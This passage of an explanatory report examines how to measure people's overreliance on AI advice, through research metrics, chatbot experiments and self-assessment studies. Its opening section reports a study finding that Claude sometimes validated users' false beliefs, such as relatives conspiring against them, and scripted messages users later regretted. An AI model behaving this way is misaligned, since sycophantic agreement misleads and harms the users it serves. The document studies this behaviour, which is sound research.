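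Claude distorted reality more often by agreeing too readily with what the user already believed, for instance that colleagues and relatives were conspiring against them, than by making things up, which it seldom did. In cases involving users' actions, Claude most commonly wrote a complete script. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest, and Claude supplied the exact words, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending them. Anthropic stresses that these users actively asked for verdicts and scripts, and usually accepted them with little resistance.

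The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred. Users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them in 0.048% of conversations, about 1 in 2,100. In 0.018%, about 1 in 5,600, users had taken actions that seemed to go against their own values. Many of these users had sent a message that Claude drafted or coached them on and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

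Sharma and colleagues think that these two figures are probably too low, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it. Classifier errors could instead make the figures too high. To test the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus 4.5 gave exactly the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is respectable agreement, but 50 conversations are too few to rule out errors that would matter for such rare events. If Opus wrongly rated just one in 150 of the screened conversations as severe for reality distortion, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of about 0.05%, almost two-thirds of the reported 0.076%. Screening could also have made the figures too low, since it dropped about 12% of the moderate and severe cases in a separate test. And since the judge and the chatbot were both versions of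 Claude, they may have made the same mistakes about which beliefs were reasonable.

### Do users like these conversations?

Sharma and colleagues also studied a different set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was well below average where there were signs that people had acted against their own values. Value judgments followed the same pattern, but that result is less firm than the one for actions because the researchers had found no confirmed example to test that classifier on.

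False beliefs were the exception. People who had apparently adopted one and acted on it still rated the conversation above average, and most of them expressed continued belief, not regret. This shows a weakness of the reflective standard in practice. The man who texts his ex-girlfriend finds out within the hour that the message was a mistake, but someone who has become convinced that his family is spying on him approves of the conversation that convinced him, and probably still would on reflection.

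A thumbs-up applies to a whole conversation, and only some users give one. It also doesn't show how the same person would have rated a less accommodating reply. The ratings are still a good reason not to treat users' satisfaction at the time as evidence of appropriate use.

Chatbots might learn this behaviour from people's preferences, since developers commonly train them with a *preference model*, a program that scores answers by how much people would like them. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each and used a preference model to pick among them. Picking the best-scoring replies barely changed the rate of disempowering ones. On those prompts, at least, the preference model neither pushed Claude towards such replies nor safeguarded against them.

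In the same rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It rose within the riskiest subjects as well, so a change in topics can't explain all of it. Sharma and colleagues do not claim to know the cause, and the rise doesn't settle whether better models will cure overreliance. If better models make fewer simple mistakes, people have less reason to complain about those, and the troubling conversations will form a larger share of the feedback even if their number stays the same. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

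A more basic problem with judging overreliance from logs of single conversations is that they seldom include the user's beliefs about the system or about herself. Suppose a woman asks Claude what to say to her sister and sends the reply word for word. She may have stopped trusting her own judgment, or she may have written three versions that morning and wanted to see a fourth. Sharma and colleagues recommend that future studies interview users and follow them across several conversations, which would let researchers ask about those beliefs.

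## Measure whether acceptance follows correctness

Researchers can't tell from a log of the woman's conversation with Claude what she would have written to her sister on her own. In an experiment, they can ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. If the questions have known answers, they can also find out whether people accept advice mainly when it is right.

### Answer, advice, second answer

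Suppose a bookkeeper in an experiment decides that an invoice is exempt from sales tax. The experimenters then show her an AI's answer, which is that the invoice is taxable, and she can keep her own answer or change it. Psychologists call this the *judge-advisor* design and have long used it to study advice from other people. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people answered before they saw the advice.

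The simplest measure is *agreement*, the share of final answers that match the AI's. It overstates reliance because it includes cases where the bookkeeper would have given that answer anyway. *Switch fraction* avoids this by measuring the share of initial disagreements in which she changes her answer to the AI's.

For numerical answers, researchers can use *weight of advice*, which measures how far someone moves towards the advice:

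weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| / |advice − first answer|.

If she first estimates a tax bill at $2,000, the AI's estimate is $3,000, and she settles on $2,600, the weight is 600/1,000 = 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

None of these measures takes account of whether the advice was right. If the true bill is $2,100, she would have done better to ignore the AI. In 2023 Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do, and *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces their formulas. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) measures how often people accept correction:

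RAIR is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, out of all cases where the person is wrong at first and the AI is right.

*Relative self-reliance* (RSR) measures how often they resist being misled:

RSR is the share of cases in which the person keeps their first answer, out of all cases where that answer is right and the AI is wrong.

The ideal score on both measures is 1. Neither measure uses cases in which the person and the AI agree from the start. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or simply thought the same.

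### A hundred invoices

Suppose two bookkeepers, Nina and Omar, classify the same 100 invoices as taxable or exempt, and happen to give the same first answers.

| Before they see the advice | Invoices |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeper and AI both right | 50 |
| Only the AI right | 30 |
| Only the bookkeeper right | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 |

Each bookkeeper would get 60 invoices right alone, and the AI gets 80 right. Nina switches to the AI's answer whenever it differs from hers. Omar switches on 24 of the 30 invoices where only the AI is right, and keeps his answer on 7 of the 10 where only he is right.

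| Measure | Nina | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answers | 50 + 30 = 80 | 50 + 24 + 7 = 81 |
| Agreement | 100% | 87% |
| Switch fraction | 40/40 = 100% | 27/40 = 67.5% |
| RAIR | 30/30 = 1 | 24/30 = 0.8 |
| RSR | 0/10 = 0 | 7/10 = 0.7 |

When the AI contradicts Omar, he switches to its answer 80% of the time if it is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. The gap of 50 percentage points measures how well he distinguishes its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Nina always switches, so her gap is zero. An employer who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference and think the two were equally good at using the AI.

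The difference would matter if the AI got worse. Suppose the tax rules change, so that the AI alone is right on 10 invoices and the bookkeeper alone is right on 30. Nina's score falls to 60. If Omar is still as good at telling when the AI is right, he scores 50 + 8 + 21 = 79.

On the original invoices, though, Nina's policy may be sensible. Omar has to think about 40 disagreements to get one more answer right, and by the checking rule that may not be worth his time. Her reliance rests on a false belief only if she thinks she is catching the AI's mistakes.

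A high RAIR can be misleading on its own. A third bookkeeper who gives the same first answers and then switches at random in 80% of disagreements would have the same RAIR as Omar. But her RSR would be only 0.2, and she could expect 50 + 24 + 2 = 76 right answers. Researchers can also raise RAIR just by making people more willing to follow advice. This may have happened in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024). RAIR was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher when explanations included examples than when they only pointed out features of the case. But RSR was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. Those ranges are wide and the comparison groups differ, so the size of either effect is very uncertain.

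An overall score for appropriate reliance can hide the same problem. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to an AI's advice improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not have a detectably different effect on how often people followed the advice when it was right than when it was wrong. People overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. If an AI is right more often than not, people's overall score will rise when they follow its advice more often, even if they are no better at telling right advice from wrong.

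### When is acceptance excessive?

Researchers don't agree on how much acceptance is too much. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, describe three rules in use. Acceptance may count as excessive if:

- it is higher than the system's accuracy;
- it is higher for wrong suggestions than for right ones;
- it is higher for wrong suggestions when the person would have been right alone than for right suggestions when the person would have been wrong alone.

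The AI is right on 80% of the invoices. Nina agrees with it on 100% and Omar on 87%, so both accept too much by the rule about accuracy. Neither accepts too much by the other two rules, because neither follows wrong advice more readily than right advice. None of the three rules distinguishes Omar, who can tell good advice from bad, from Nina, who never tries. The difference between how often a bookkeeper switches to right advice and how often they switch to wrong advice does distinguish them, so it is probably the best single figure to ask for, provided that accuracy is reported beside it.

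Studies use the word "overreliance" for two different rates. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed take what they call the traditional view, which counts any wrong final answer that follows wrong advice. By that count, Omar over-relied on 13 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, or 65%, but he had reached ten of those 13 answers before he saw the advice. Another ten studies use Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which counts only the other ten cases. The AI misled him in 3 of those, or 30%. Before comparing one product's overreliance rate of 65% with another's 30%, a reader should check that the two studies counted the same thing.

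Plain accuracy was the most common measure in the review, which 16 of the 22 studies reported. It is useful, but Nina and Omar score almost the same on it.

### Three experiments with a misleading chatbot

Shaw and Nave chose a design closer to everyday use, in which participants could ask a chatbot for help whenever they liked, without having to answer first. The experiments involved 1,372 people, including a small extra online sample used to check the first result.

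Everyone got seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles, each with a wrong answer that comes quickly to mind. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 by itself.

The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o inside the survey page. Hidden instructions specified which answer to give when a participant asked about the current puzzle. It gave the right answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and confidently gave the intuitive but wrong answer on the rest, with a short explanation each time. Because the wrong answers were assigned at random, they did not fall mainly on the harder puzzles, as a real system's errors might.

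The first experiment, in a university laboratory, had 359 participants, of whom 121 worked without AI and 238 had the chatbot. People without AI got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer incorrectly. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

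Access to the chatbot also made people more confident in their answers. They rated their confidence at 77.0 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 65.3 for people without it. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to receive more of the chatbot's wrong answers. Participants who trusted AI more were also more likely to follow it when it was wrong, while those who did better on a short test of reasoning ability were less likely to.

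In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot for all but one of the puzzles, and about half of them had only 30 seconds for each. Time pressure lowered accuracy whether or not people used the AI much. Among those who consulted the chatbot at most once, accuracy was 51.5% without the limit and 34.0% with it. Under time pressure, people who consulted it more often scored 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

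The third experiment tested whether people would follow wrong advice less often if they had a reason to be careful and could see their mistakes. Of 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. When they asked for advice and it was wrong, they overrode it 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed right advice slightly more often.

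In the table, the unaided figures for the second and third experiments come from a single puzzle that each person had to solve without the chatbot. The figure with AI in the first row is a simple average of 71.0% and 31.5%.

| Condition | Right without AI | Right with AI, on average | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap in following, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 51.3% | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
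| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Second, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 38.9% | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Third, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

In most conditions people barely distinguished right advice from wrong. With 30 seconds per puzzle they even followed wrong advice slightly more often, although the change from the untimed group was not statistically significant. Payment and feedback produced by far the widest gap between following right and wrong advice, without making people distrust everything the chatbot told them. This gap is better evidence that people judged the advice more accurately than a drop in following wrong advice alone, since people can also follow less wrong advice by ignoring all advice.

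Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments and looked at cases where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. People followed the chatbot in 73.2% of these cases, rejected its answer and found the right one in 19.7%, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong in 7.1%. Shaw and Nave also describe correct responding as over 16 times greater when the chatbot was right, but this figure compares odds, and reading it as a ratio of scores exaggerates the difference. In the first experiment, people got a little over twice as many puzzles right when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

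### How much of this was surrender?

Shaw and Nave interpret these results as cognitive surrender. The chatbot's answers almost certainly changed what people wrote, because the experiments randomized which answers were wrong. It is less clear whether people gave up thinking, or whether they would have done better without the chatbot.

In the first experiment, using the chatbot raised accuracy by about 5 points on average, even though the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People gained 25 points when it was right and lost 14 when it was wrong. One reason is that people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so there were more wrong answers to correct than right ones to spoil. The advantage disappeared in the group with payment and feedback, who scored 63.3% with the chatbot and 64.2% without it. They could already solve most of the puzzles, so they had little to gain from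 a source that was right only half the time.

The experimenters also chose the error rate of one in two. If people had behaved as they did in the first experiment, but with a chatbot that got 95% of these puzzles right, their average accuracy would have been 0.95 × 71.0% + 0.05 × 31.5% ≈ 69%, or 23 points higher than without a chatbot. People used to a chatbot that handles short puzzles well might reasonably have expected this one to do so too. Their belief that "the system can do this" would have been false only because the experimenters had secretly tampered with the chatbot. That belief was harder to justify for participants who received feedback.

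The figure of 79.8% is harder to interpret because each wrong answer was the intuitive error that many people make without help. Somebody who gave the same answer as the chatbot may not have got it from the chatbot. A person might think "10 cents", ask the chatbot, see "10 cents" and write it down. Shaw and Nave would count this as surrender, although it is closer to a false second opinion.

The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how often the chatbot turned a right answer into a wrong one. For every 100 puzzles on which the chatbot was set to be wrong, participants consulted it on about 53 and followed it on about 42. They got 68.5 of the 100 wrong, compared with 54.2 for people without AI, a difference of about 14 errors. So roughly a third of the 42 followed answers replaced a right answer, and most of the rest went to people who would have been wrong anyway. The true share could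 be higher than a third if arguing with the chatbot also led some people to the right answer. The same calculation for right advice suggests that about half of the answers people followed replaced a wrong one.

Researchers can't replace this estimate with RAIR and RSR without people's first answers. An experiment could improve on it by having the chatbot make some errors that hardly anyone makes alone, such as pricing the ball at 35 cents. If people followed four in five of those errors, they would be adopting the chatbot's answer. If they followed far fewer, much of the original figure would reflect intuitions people already had.

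Participants also decided when to consult the chatbot, presumably more often when they were stuck. The 79.8% figure therefore covers only advice that people asked for, and it may be too high for advice that appears unasked. Over all the puzzles with a faulty chatbot, not just those where people consulted it, they took the wrong answer about 42% of the time. We also can't attribute the difference between frequent and occasional users to use alone. In the second experiment, frequent users trusted AI more and enjoyed effortful thinking less, so they may have been easier to mislead from the start.

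Finally, these puzzles are unusual because psychologists wrote them to make a wrong answer feel right. In ordinary work, people might catch more of a chatbot's errors than Shaw and Nave's participants did if they know the subject well enough for an error to look odd, or fewer if they have no intuition about it. Shaw and Nave recommend testing other kinds of reasoning, real settings and repeated use.

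The second and third experiments repeat the basic result with new participants, most of them online. But all three experiments came from the same researchers and used the same seven puzzles, so they can't show how far the result extends. Other work suggests that people often follow wrong advice on other tasks, though the rate varies. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* overrode about 40% of the wrong advice, close to the share in Shaw and Nave's group with payment and feedback. Even the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment often missed errors. It is safer to conclude that people often fail to reject wrong advice than to expect 80% of users to follow it.

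### The problem with asking for a first answer

The judge-advisor design would have solved one of Shaw and Nave's problems but created another, because asking people to answer before they see the advice makes them think about the question. Someone who normally pastes the question straight into a chatbot may look much more discerning in such an experiment than at work. So RAIR and RSR are probably better measures of what people can do when they think first than of what they usually do.

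A person's first answer may also stop being independent of the AI after a while. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 people decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from an AI. One version of the AI was trained on data with too many dengue cases. The researchers realised during the work that repeated advice could affect the answers people gave before seeing the next piece of advice, so they added an analysis of changes over time.

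This could make someone's reliance look better while it was getting worse. Suppose that after a year Omar has picked up some of the AI's mistakes. On five of the ten invoices that only he used to get right, he now gives the AI's wrong answer before he sees it. RSR no longer counts those five, because he and the AI agree from the start. If he keeps his answer on four of the remaining five, his RSR rises from 0.7 to 0.8, but his score falls from 81 to 78 (50 + 24 + 4). Researchers would notice this only if they also tracked how often his first answers were right.

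### Long conversations and delegated work

To calculate RAIR and RSR, researchers need a question, a piece of advice and a right answer, and a long conversation may not contain any of these in a form they can score. Suppose the analyst spends an hour discussing the supply contract with a chatbot. In its second reply, the chatbot presents the decision as staying or leaving, and neither she nor the chatbot mentions renegotiating the price. By the end she has a firm opinion that she didn't have at the beginning. She had no first answer to switch from, and the most important influence on her opinion may have been the option that never came up. Ibrahim and colleagues make the same general objection to the judge-advisor design, which requires researchers to separate the user's contribution from the AI's.

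The analyst may also accept only part of a reply. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether someone has relied on a model if they accept its argument but not its recommendation, or the reverse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites earlier research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion. Suppose the analyst correctly thinks the company can leave, and the chatbot agrees but cites the wrong clause. A study that scores only the conclusion will miss the error, and she may quote the wrong clause to the supplier. If she asks whether the company *should* leave, there may be no correct answer from which to calculate RAIR or RSR.

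For written work, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing the AI's text with the user's final version. One measure is *edit distance*, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other. It doesn't require a first answer from the user, but it measures how much wording they kept, not whether they kept the right things. Suppose a chatbot drafts a 400-word letter that wrongly says the company may terminate. An analyst who inserts the word "not" rejects the letter's main claim by changing 0.25% of its words. If she instead rewrites every sentence in her own style but leaves the mistake in, she changes nearly everything and still follows the AI's wrong advice. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose measuring similarity in meaning, which would handle the rewritten letter better but might still miss the added "not", since the rest of the letter is unchanged.

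Some researchers ask people about their intentions instead. Figliè and colleagues compared a chatbot with an ordinary dashboard of charts among 134 people who make decisions in industry. Because the dashboard gave no recommendations to accept or reject, they compared the two by asking participants how willing they would be to rely on the system for later decisions. Such answers are only a rough guide to behaviour, and may also reflect how people use the system. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the AI less, while those who made more use of its explanations reported relying on it more.

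Delegated work is even harder to measure. Suppose the analyst gives 300 contracts to an AI agent, a system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, and gets back a table showing which ones the company can leave early. To calculate her RSR, researchers would need her own answer for each contract before she saw the table, so she would have to do all the work she wanted to delegate.

A sample wouldn't help much. If the agent is right on 95% of the contracts and the analyst would be right on half of the rest, only one contract in 40 would show whether she can resist bad advice. She would have to read about 800 contracts to get 20 such cases, and she has only 300. She would need even more if the agent were more accurate.

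Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using planted errors, like those in the bookkeeper's old invoices, which avoid this difficulty. Suppose a colleague changed 20 correct entries in the table to wrong ones. The share of these that the analyst corrected, and the share of correct entries that she spoiled, would together show how well she tells correct entries from wrong ones, without a first answer for each contract. But the planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, and the colleague can plant them only in entries that exist. If the agent mistook 15 amended contracts for duplicates and discarded them at the start, the analyst has accepted 15 decisions that don't appear in the table.

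## Measure whether users know which abilities are their own

A colleague can plant 20 errors in the agent's table and count how many the analyst corrects, but the count doesn't show how many she expected to correct. If she corrects 8 after expecting to correct 18, she has a false belief about her ability to check. If she expected to correct 8, she doesn't. The colleague therefore has to ask for her prediction before she starts and compare it with the result.

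### Four judgements about the same work

Suppose the analyst has just answered 20 questions about contracts with a chatbot's help. Her colleague could ask her to judge four different things.

| Judgement | Question | What it may mean if her answer is too high |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in an answer | How sure are you that this answer is right? | She is wrong about the chatbot, about herself or only about this question. |
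| Performance with the AI | How many of the 20 did you get right with the chatbot? | She overestimates the chatbot, or her own skill at correcting it. |
| Ability without the AI | How many would you get right alone? | She wrongly believes "I can now do this" or "I could still do it". |
| Help from the AI | How much did the chatbot improve your score, or how much time did it save? | She overestimates the chatbot, or underestimates what she could do alone. |

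Only the question about her ability without the chatbot directly tests whether she mistakes its ability for her own. Suppose she copies all the chatbot's answers and thinks 17 are right when only 13 are. If she also correctly predicts that she would get 9 right alone, she knows what she can do and has overestimated the chatbot, not herself.

### People who searched and thought they knew

Psychologists were studying this confusion before chatbots became common. In 2015 Fisher, Goddu and Keil had people look up explanations online, such as how a zip works. Afterwards, they rated their ability to explain unrelated subjects more highly than people who hadn't searched did. Ward reported in 2021 that people who had answered general-knowledge questions with Google became more confident in their own memory and predicted that they would do better on a later test without Google. In both studies, people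 seemed to mistake access to information for their own knowledge.

Both papers contained several experiments, and Eliseev and Marsh replicated the result about explanations in 2023. People who had searched rated themselves more highly than people who had read the same explanations without searching. This is good evidence that searching can raise people's opinion of their own knowledge. Chatbots may not have the same effect, because someone who searches has to choose a page and find the answer in it, while a chatbot's user receives an answer and can see that the chatbot wrote it.

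### Twenty law-school questions

The best-known experiments on chatbots and self-assessment are in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), whose journal version is titled *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*. In the first experiment, 246 people in the United States answered 20 logical reasoning questions from the Law School Admission Test. They had to send ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least one message about each question. Before and after the test, they estimated their scores with and without ChatGPT, and they also estimated how ChatGPT would do alone.

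Nobody in this experiment took the test without AI, so Fernandes and colleagues compared participants with 3,543 people who had answered the same questions unaided in an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues. The table uses that group's average as the unaided score.

| Score out of 20 | Average estimate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT, estimated afterwards | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| Without ChatGPT, estimated beforehand | 11.6 | 9.5 (norm group) |
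| Without ChatGPT, estimated afterwards | 11.6 | 9.5 (norm group) |
| ChatGPT alone, estimated afterwards | 17.7 | 13.7 |

People using ChatGPT scored about 3.5 points higher than the norm group did without it, and they overestimated their own scores by about 3.5 points. The paper rounds these figures to three and four points, respectively. In a news article on the study, *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, Dolan (2025) writes that the AI's help "created an illusion of competence".

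The estimates in the table suggest a different illusion. People thought that ChatGPT alone would get nearly 18 questions right, about four more than it did. If they mostly copied its answers, as 59% of them described doing, this belief is enough to explain why they thought they had done so well. (The estimates for ChatGPT alone vary too much for a 20-question test, so some people must have typed impossible numbers. The averages were still 17.7 and 18.0 in the two of four score groups that don't show this problem.)

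Meanwhile, their estimate of their unaided ability hardly changed, from 11.64 before the test to 11.61 after it. They may have repeated their earlier answer, and one session of about 40 minutes may be too short to change how people see their abilities. But if working with ChatGPT had convinced many of them that they could now answer such questions alone, the second estimate should have been higher.

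By these figures, people estimated 4.9 more right answers with ChatGPT than without it, but the actual gain was about 3.5, so they overestimated its help by between one and two questions.

### Do people overestimate as much without AI?

A norm group can show roughly how much ChatGPT raised scores if the two groups are similar. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT made people worse at judging themselves, because the norm group took the test at another time and with different instructions. Those differences may affect people's estimates more than their scores.

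The second experiment avoided this problem by randomly assigning new participants to work with or without ChatGPT. Both groups expected a bonus for estimating their scores accurately. Fernandes and colleagues analysed the results of 452 people.

| Group | Score | Estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT (245 people) | 13.31 | 17.13 | 3.82 |
| Without AI (207 people) | 9.71 | 13.62 | 3.91 |

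People without AI overestimated their scores by just as much, four points. ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 points and estimates by 3.5, so people had a fairly good idea of how much better the joint result was. The norm group had been a good guide to unaided scores (9.45 against 9.71) but a poor one to unaided self-assessment. In the first experiment, the statistical measure of overestimation was about twice as high with ChatGPT as in the norm group, but in the second it was no higher than in the group without AI.

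A person who scores 13 can overestimate by at most 7 points, while a person who scores 10 can overestimate by 10, so the ceiling may hide some extra overconfidence among ChatGPT's users. The experiment still gives no good reason to think that ChatGPT made people overestimate more than they would have alone.

Confidence in single answers follows a similar pattern. On a scale from 0 to 100, ChatGPT's users rated their confidence in wrong answers at 83, while people working alone rated theirs at 73. Shaw and Nave's participants also became more confident when they had a chatbot. But ChatGPT's users also got more answers right. If we read the scale as percentages, which is only a rough guide, confidence exceeded accuracy by about 18 points with ChatGPT and 27 without it. Both groups were about equally bad at knowing which answers were wrong. Given one right and one wrong answer from the same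 person, choosing the one with the higher confidence rating would identify the right answer about 62% of the time with ChatGPT and 61% without, compared with 50% by guessing.

Dolan adds that low and high scorers with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by similar amounts. The tendency of people who do badly at something to overestimate themselves most, called the *Dunning-Kruger effect*, did disappear with ChatGPT in Fernandes and colleagues' statistical model. But in the raw figures from the first experiment, the lowest-scoring group overestimated by 4.5 points and the highest by 1.7. The gap is partly due to the test's maximum score, since people with 16 right answers can't overestimate by more than four. The model shows that the usual pattern weakened, not that everyone overestimated equally.

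### Does knowing about AI help?

In both experiments, people who rated their own technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores by more. In *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, a news item from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, the researcher Robin Welsch concludes that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". That is too strong, because the correlations were 0.21 and 0.20, which means technical understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. Fernandes and colleagues measured two other parts of AI literacy. Critical appraisal of AI was significantly linked to overestimation only in the second experiment, and practical use of AI was not significantly linked to it in either.

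All these scores were self-reported. Someone who generally thinks well of himself may exaggerate both his knowledge of AI and his test result, without one exaggeration causing the other. Still, the results give a manager reason to doubt that an employee who can explain how a language model works is therefore a good judge of what she achieves with it.

### Time that people think they save

Users also have to judge how much an AI helps them, and Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found large errors in these judgments in *The efficiency-gain illusion*. Their three experiments involved 2,691 people and 24 tasks chosen to take under five minutes without help, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist and writing a thank-you message.

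In one experiment, some people predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them either alone or with a chatbot. The predictions implied that the chatbot would save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Predictions were about right for working alone (99.0 seconds predicted, 93.7 actual) but far too low for working with the chatbot (43.3 predicted, 86.2 actual). On the easier tasks, people took ten seconds longer with the chatbot. Typing or pasting in the request took longer than reading the reply, and some of the tasks took less time than either step.

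They made the opposite error about effort. On a seven-point scale, people correctly predicted how much effort they would need with the chatbot, but expected working alone to take more effort than it did (2.66 predicted, 2.36 actual). So they overestimated the chatbot's benefit partly because they underestimated how easily they could work without it.

People also used the chatbot on an average of 47% of tasks, whereas a separate group predicted that they themselves would use it on 33%. This difference in averages doesn't show that any particular person misjudged their own habits.

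A further experiment tested whether experience corrects the error. Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with the chatbot and others do two tasks alone, then let everyone choose whether to use it for two easy tasks. Those who had started with the chatbot used it on 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. The first group was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Yu and colleagues warn that use and misjudgement could reinforce each other, but they followed people for only one session. People may also have kept using the chatbot because they had just been using it.

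None of this shows a false transfer of ability. A chatbot can add 27 and 56, and the people who asked it to presumably knew they could add them themselves. They misjudged whether asking was worth the time.

An older trial found the same kind of error in skilled work. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had 16 experienced software developers work on their own projects, with AI allowed on some tasks and not on others. AI made the developers 19% slower, as Yu and colleagues mention. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved about 20%.

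That result no longer describes current tools. In February 2026, METR reported that developers from the original trial who took part in a follow-up seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, with a plausible range from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thought this figure was unreliable and probably too low, because some developers had avoided submitting tasks they didn't want to do without AI. A developer who believes AI saves her a fifth of her time may have been wrong in 2025 and right a year later without getting any better at judging it.

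Even a proper comparison of work with and without AI can exaggerate how much the system contributes. Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* describes a placebo effect, in which people do better because they expect help. If the analyst works faster when she thinks a chatbot is assisting her, part of the improvement is her own.

### When people lose confidence in themselves

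Some evidence goes directly against the idea that using AI leads people to believe "I can now do this". In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 people write an argumentative essay of at least 300 words with a chatbot. Before each request, participants rated their *self-efficacy*, or confidence that they could complete the task on their own, from 1 to 7.

Self-efficacy fell by an average of 0.115 points with each exchange, while trust in the chatbot rose by 0.111. Most participants (56.6%) ended roughly where they started, but 27.5% finished at least two points lower and 4.0% at least two points higher. Another 10.9% lost at least two points along the way and then recovered. Participants whose self-efficacy fell asked the chatbot to edit their text more often than those whose self-efficacy stayed stable. Those who recovered asked it for feedback more often than those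 who didn't.

We can't tell whether the chatbot caused the fall in confidence, because Park and colleagues had no group writing without one. Writing an essay in 30 minutes might lower anyone's confidence. The first rating was also about academic writing in general, while the later ones were about the essay at hand, so the change of question may explain some of the drop. Losing confidence may have led participants to ask for edits, or the edits may have made their own writing look worse to them.

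The participants also didn't write a comparable essay alone, so nobody knows whether their lower ratings were more accurate. Their average rating was about 6 out of 7 at the start. Someone whose rating fell from 6 to 4 may have realised she isn't as good as she thought, or she may have started to doubt a skill she still has.

In a survey of 1,923 adults, those who said AI did most of the thinking also reported less confidence in their own reasoning, which fits Park and colleagues' result. The survey can't show which came first, since people who doubt their reasoning have more cause to hand it over. But if using AI generally led people to claim its abilities as their own, we would expect the heaviest users to be more confident in themselves.

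*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test because it compared people's predictions with what they could do. Its 704 participants practised fraction arithmetic, some without AI and the rest with an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. They then predicted their scores on a test without AI and took it. All the groups did better than they had predicted, and the size of the error didn't differ significantly between them. Practising with the assistant did not noticeably inflate people's view of what they could do alone, but most adults learned fractions at school and may judge themselves differently on something new.

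Maier and colleagues also cite a contrary result from a school experiment by Bastani and colleagues. Students who had practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did worse in a later exam without it, and didn't recognise the decline.

### Do these findings conflict?

Most of these findings don't conflict, because they concern different judgements. The analyst may be too sure that a memo is right, expect the chatbot to save her more time than it does, and doubt that she could have written the memo herself. The same person could overestimate her scores with ChatGPT, as Fernandes and colleagues' participants did, and become less sure of what she could do without a chatbot, as Park and colleagues' participants did.

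The search-engine experiments and Park and colleagues' study are in tension, since both asked people about their own ability. The visibility of the outside help may explain the difference. People can quickly come to feel that they already knew an answer they found through a search, but when a chatbot produces a polished essay in ten seconds, they may compare their own ability unfavorably with the chatbot's. A chatbot that supplies a single fact may therefore have an effect closer to Google's. Based on these experiments alone, this is a guess.

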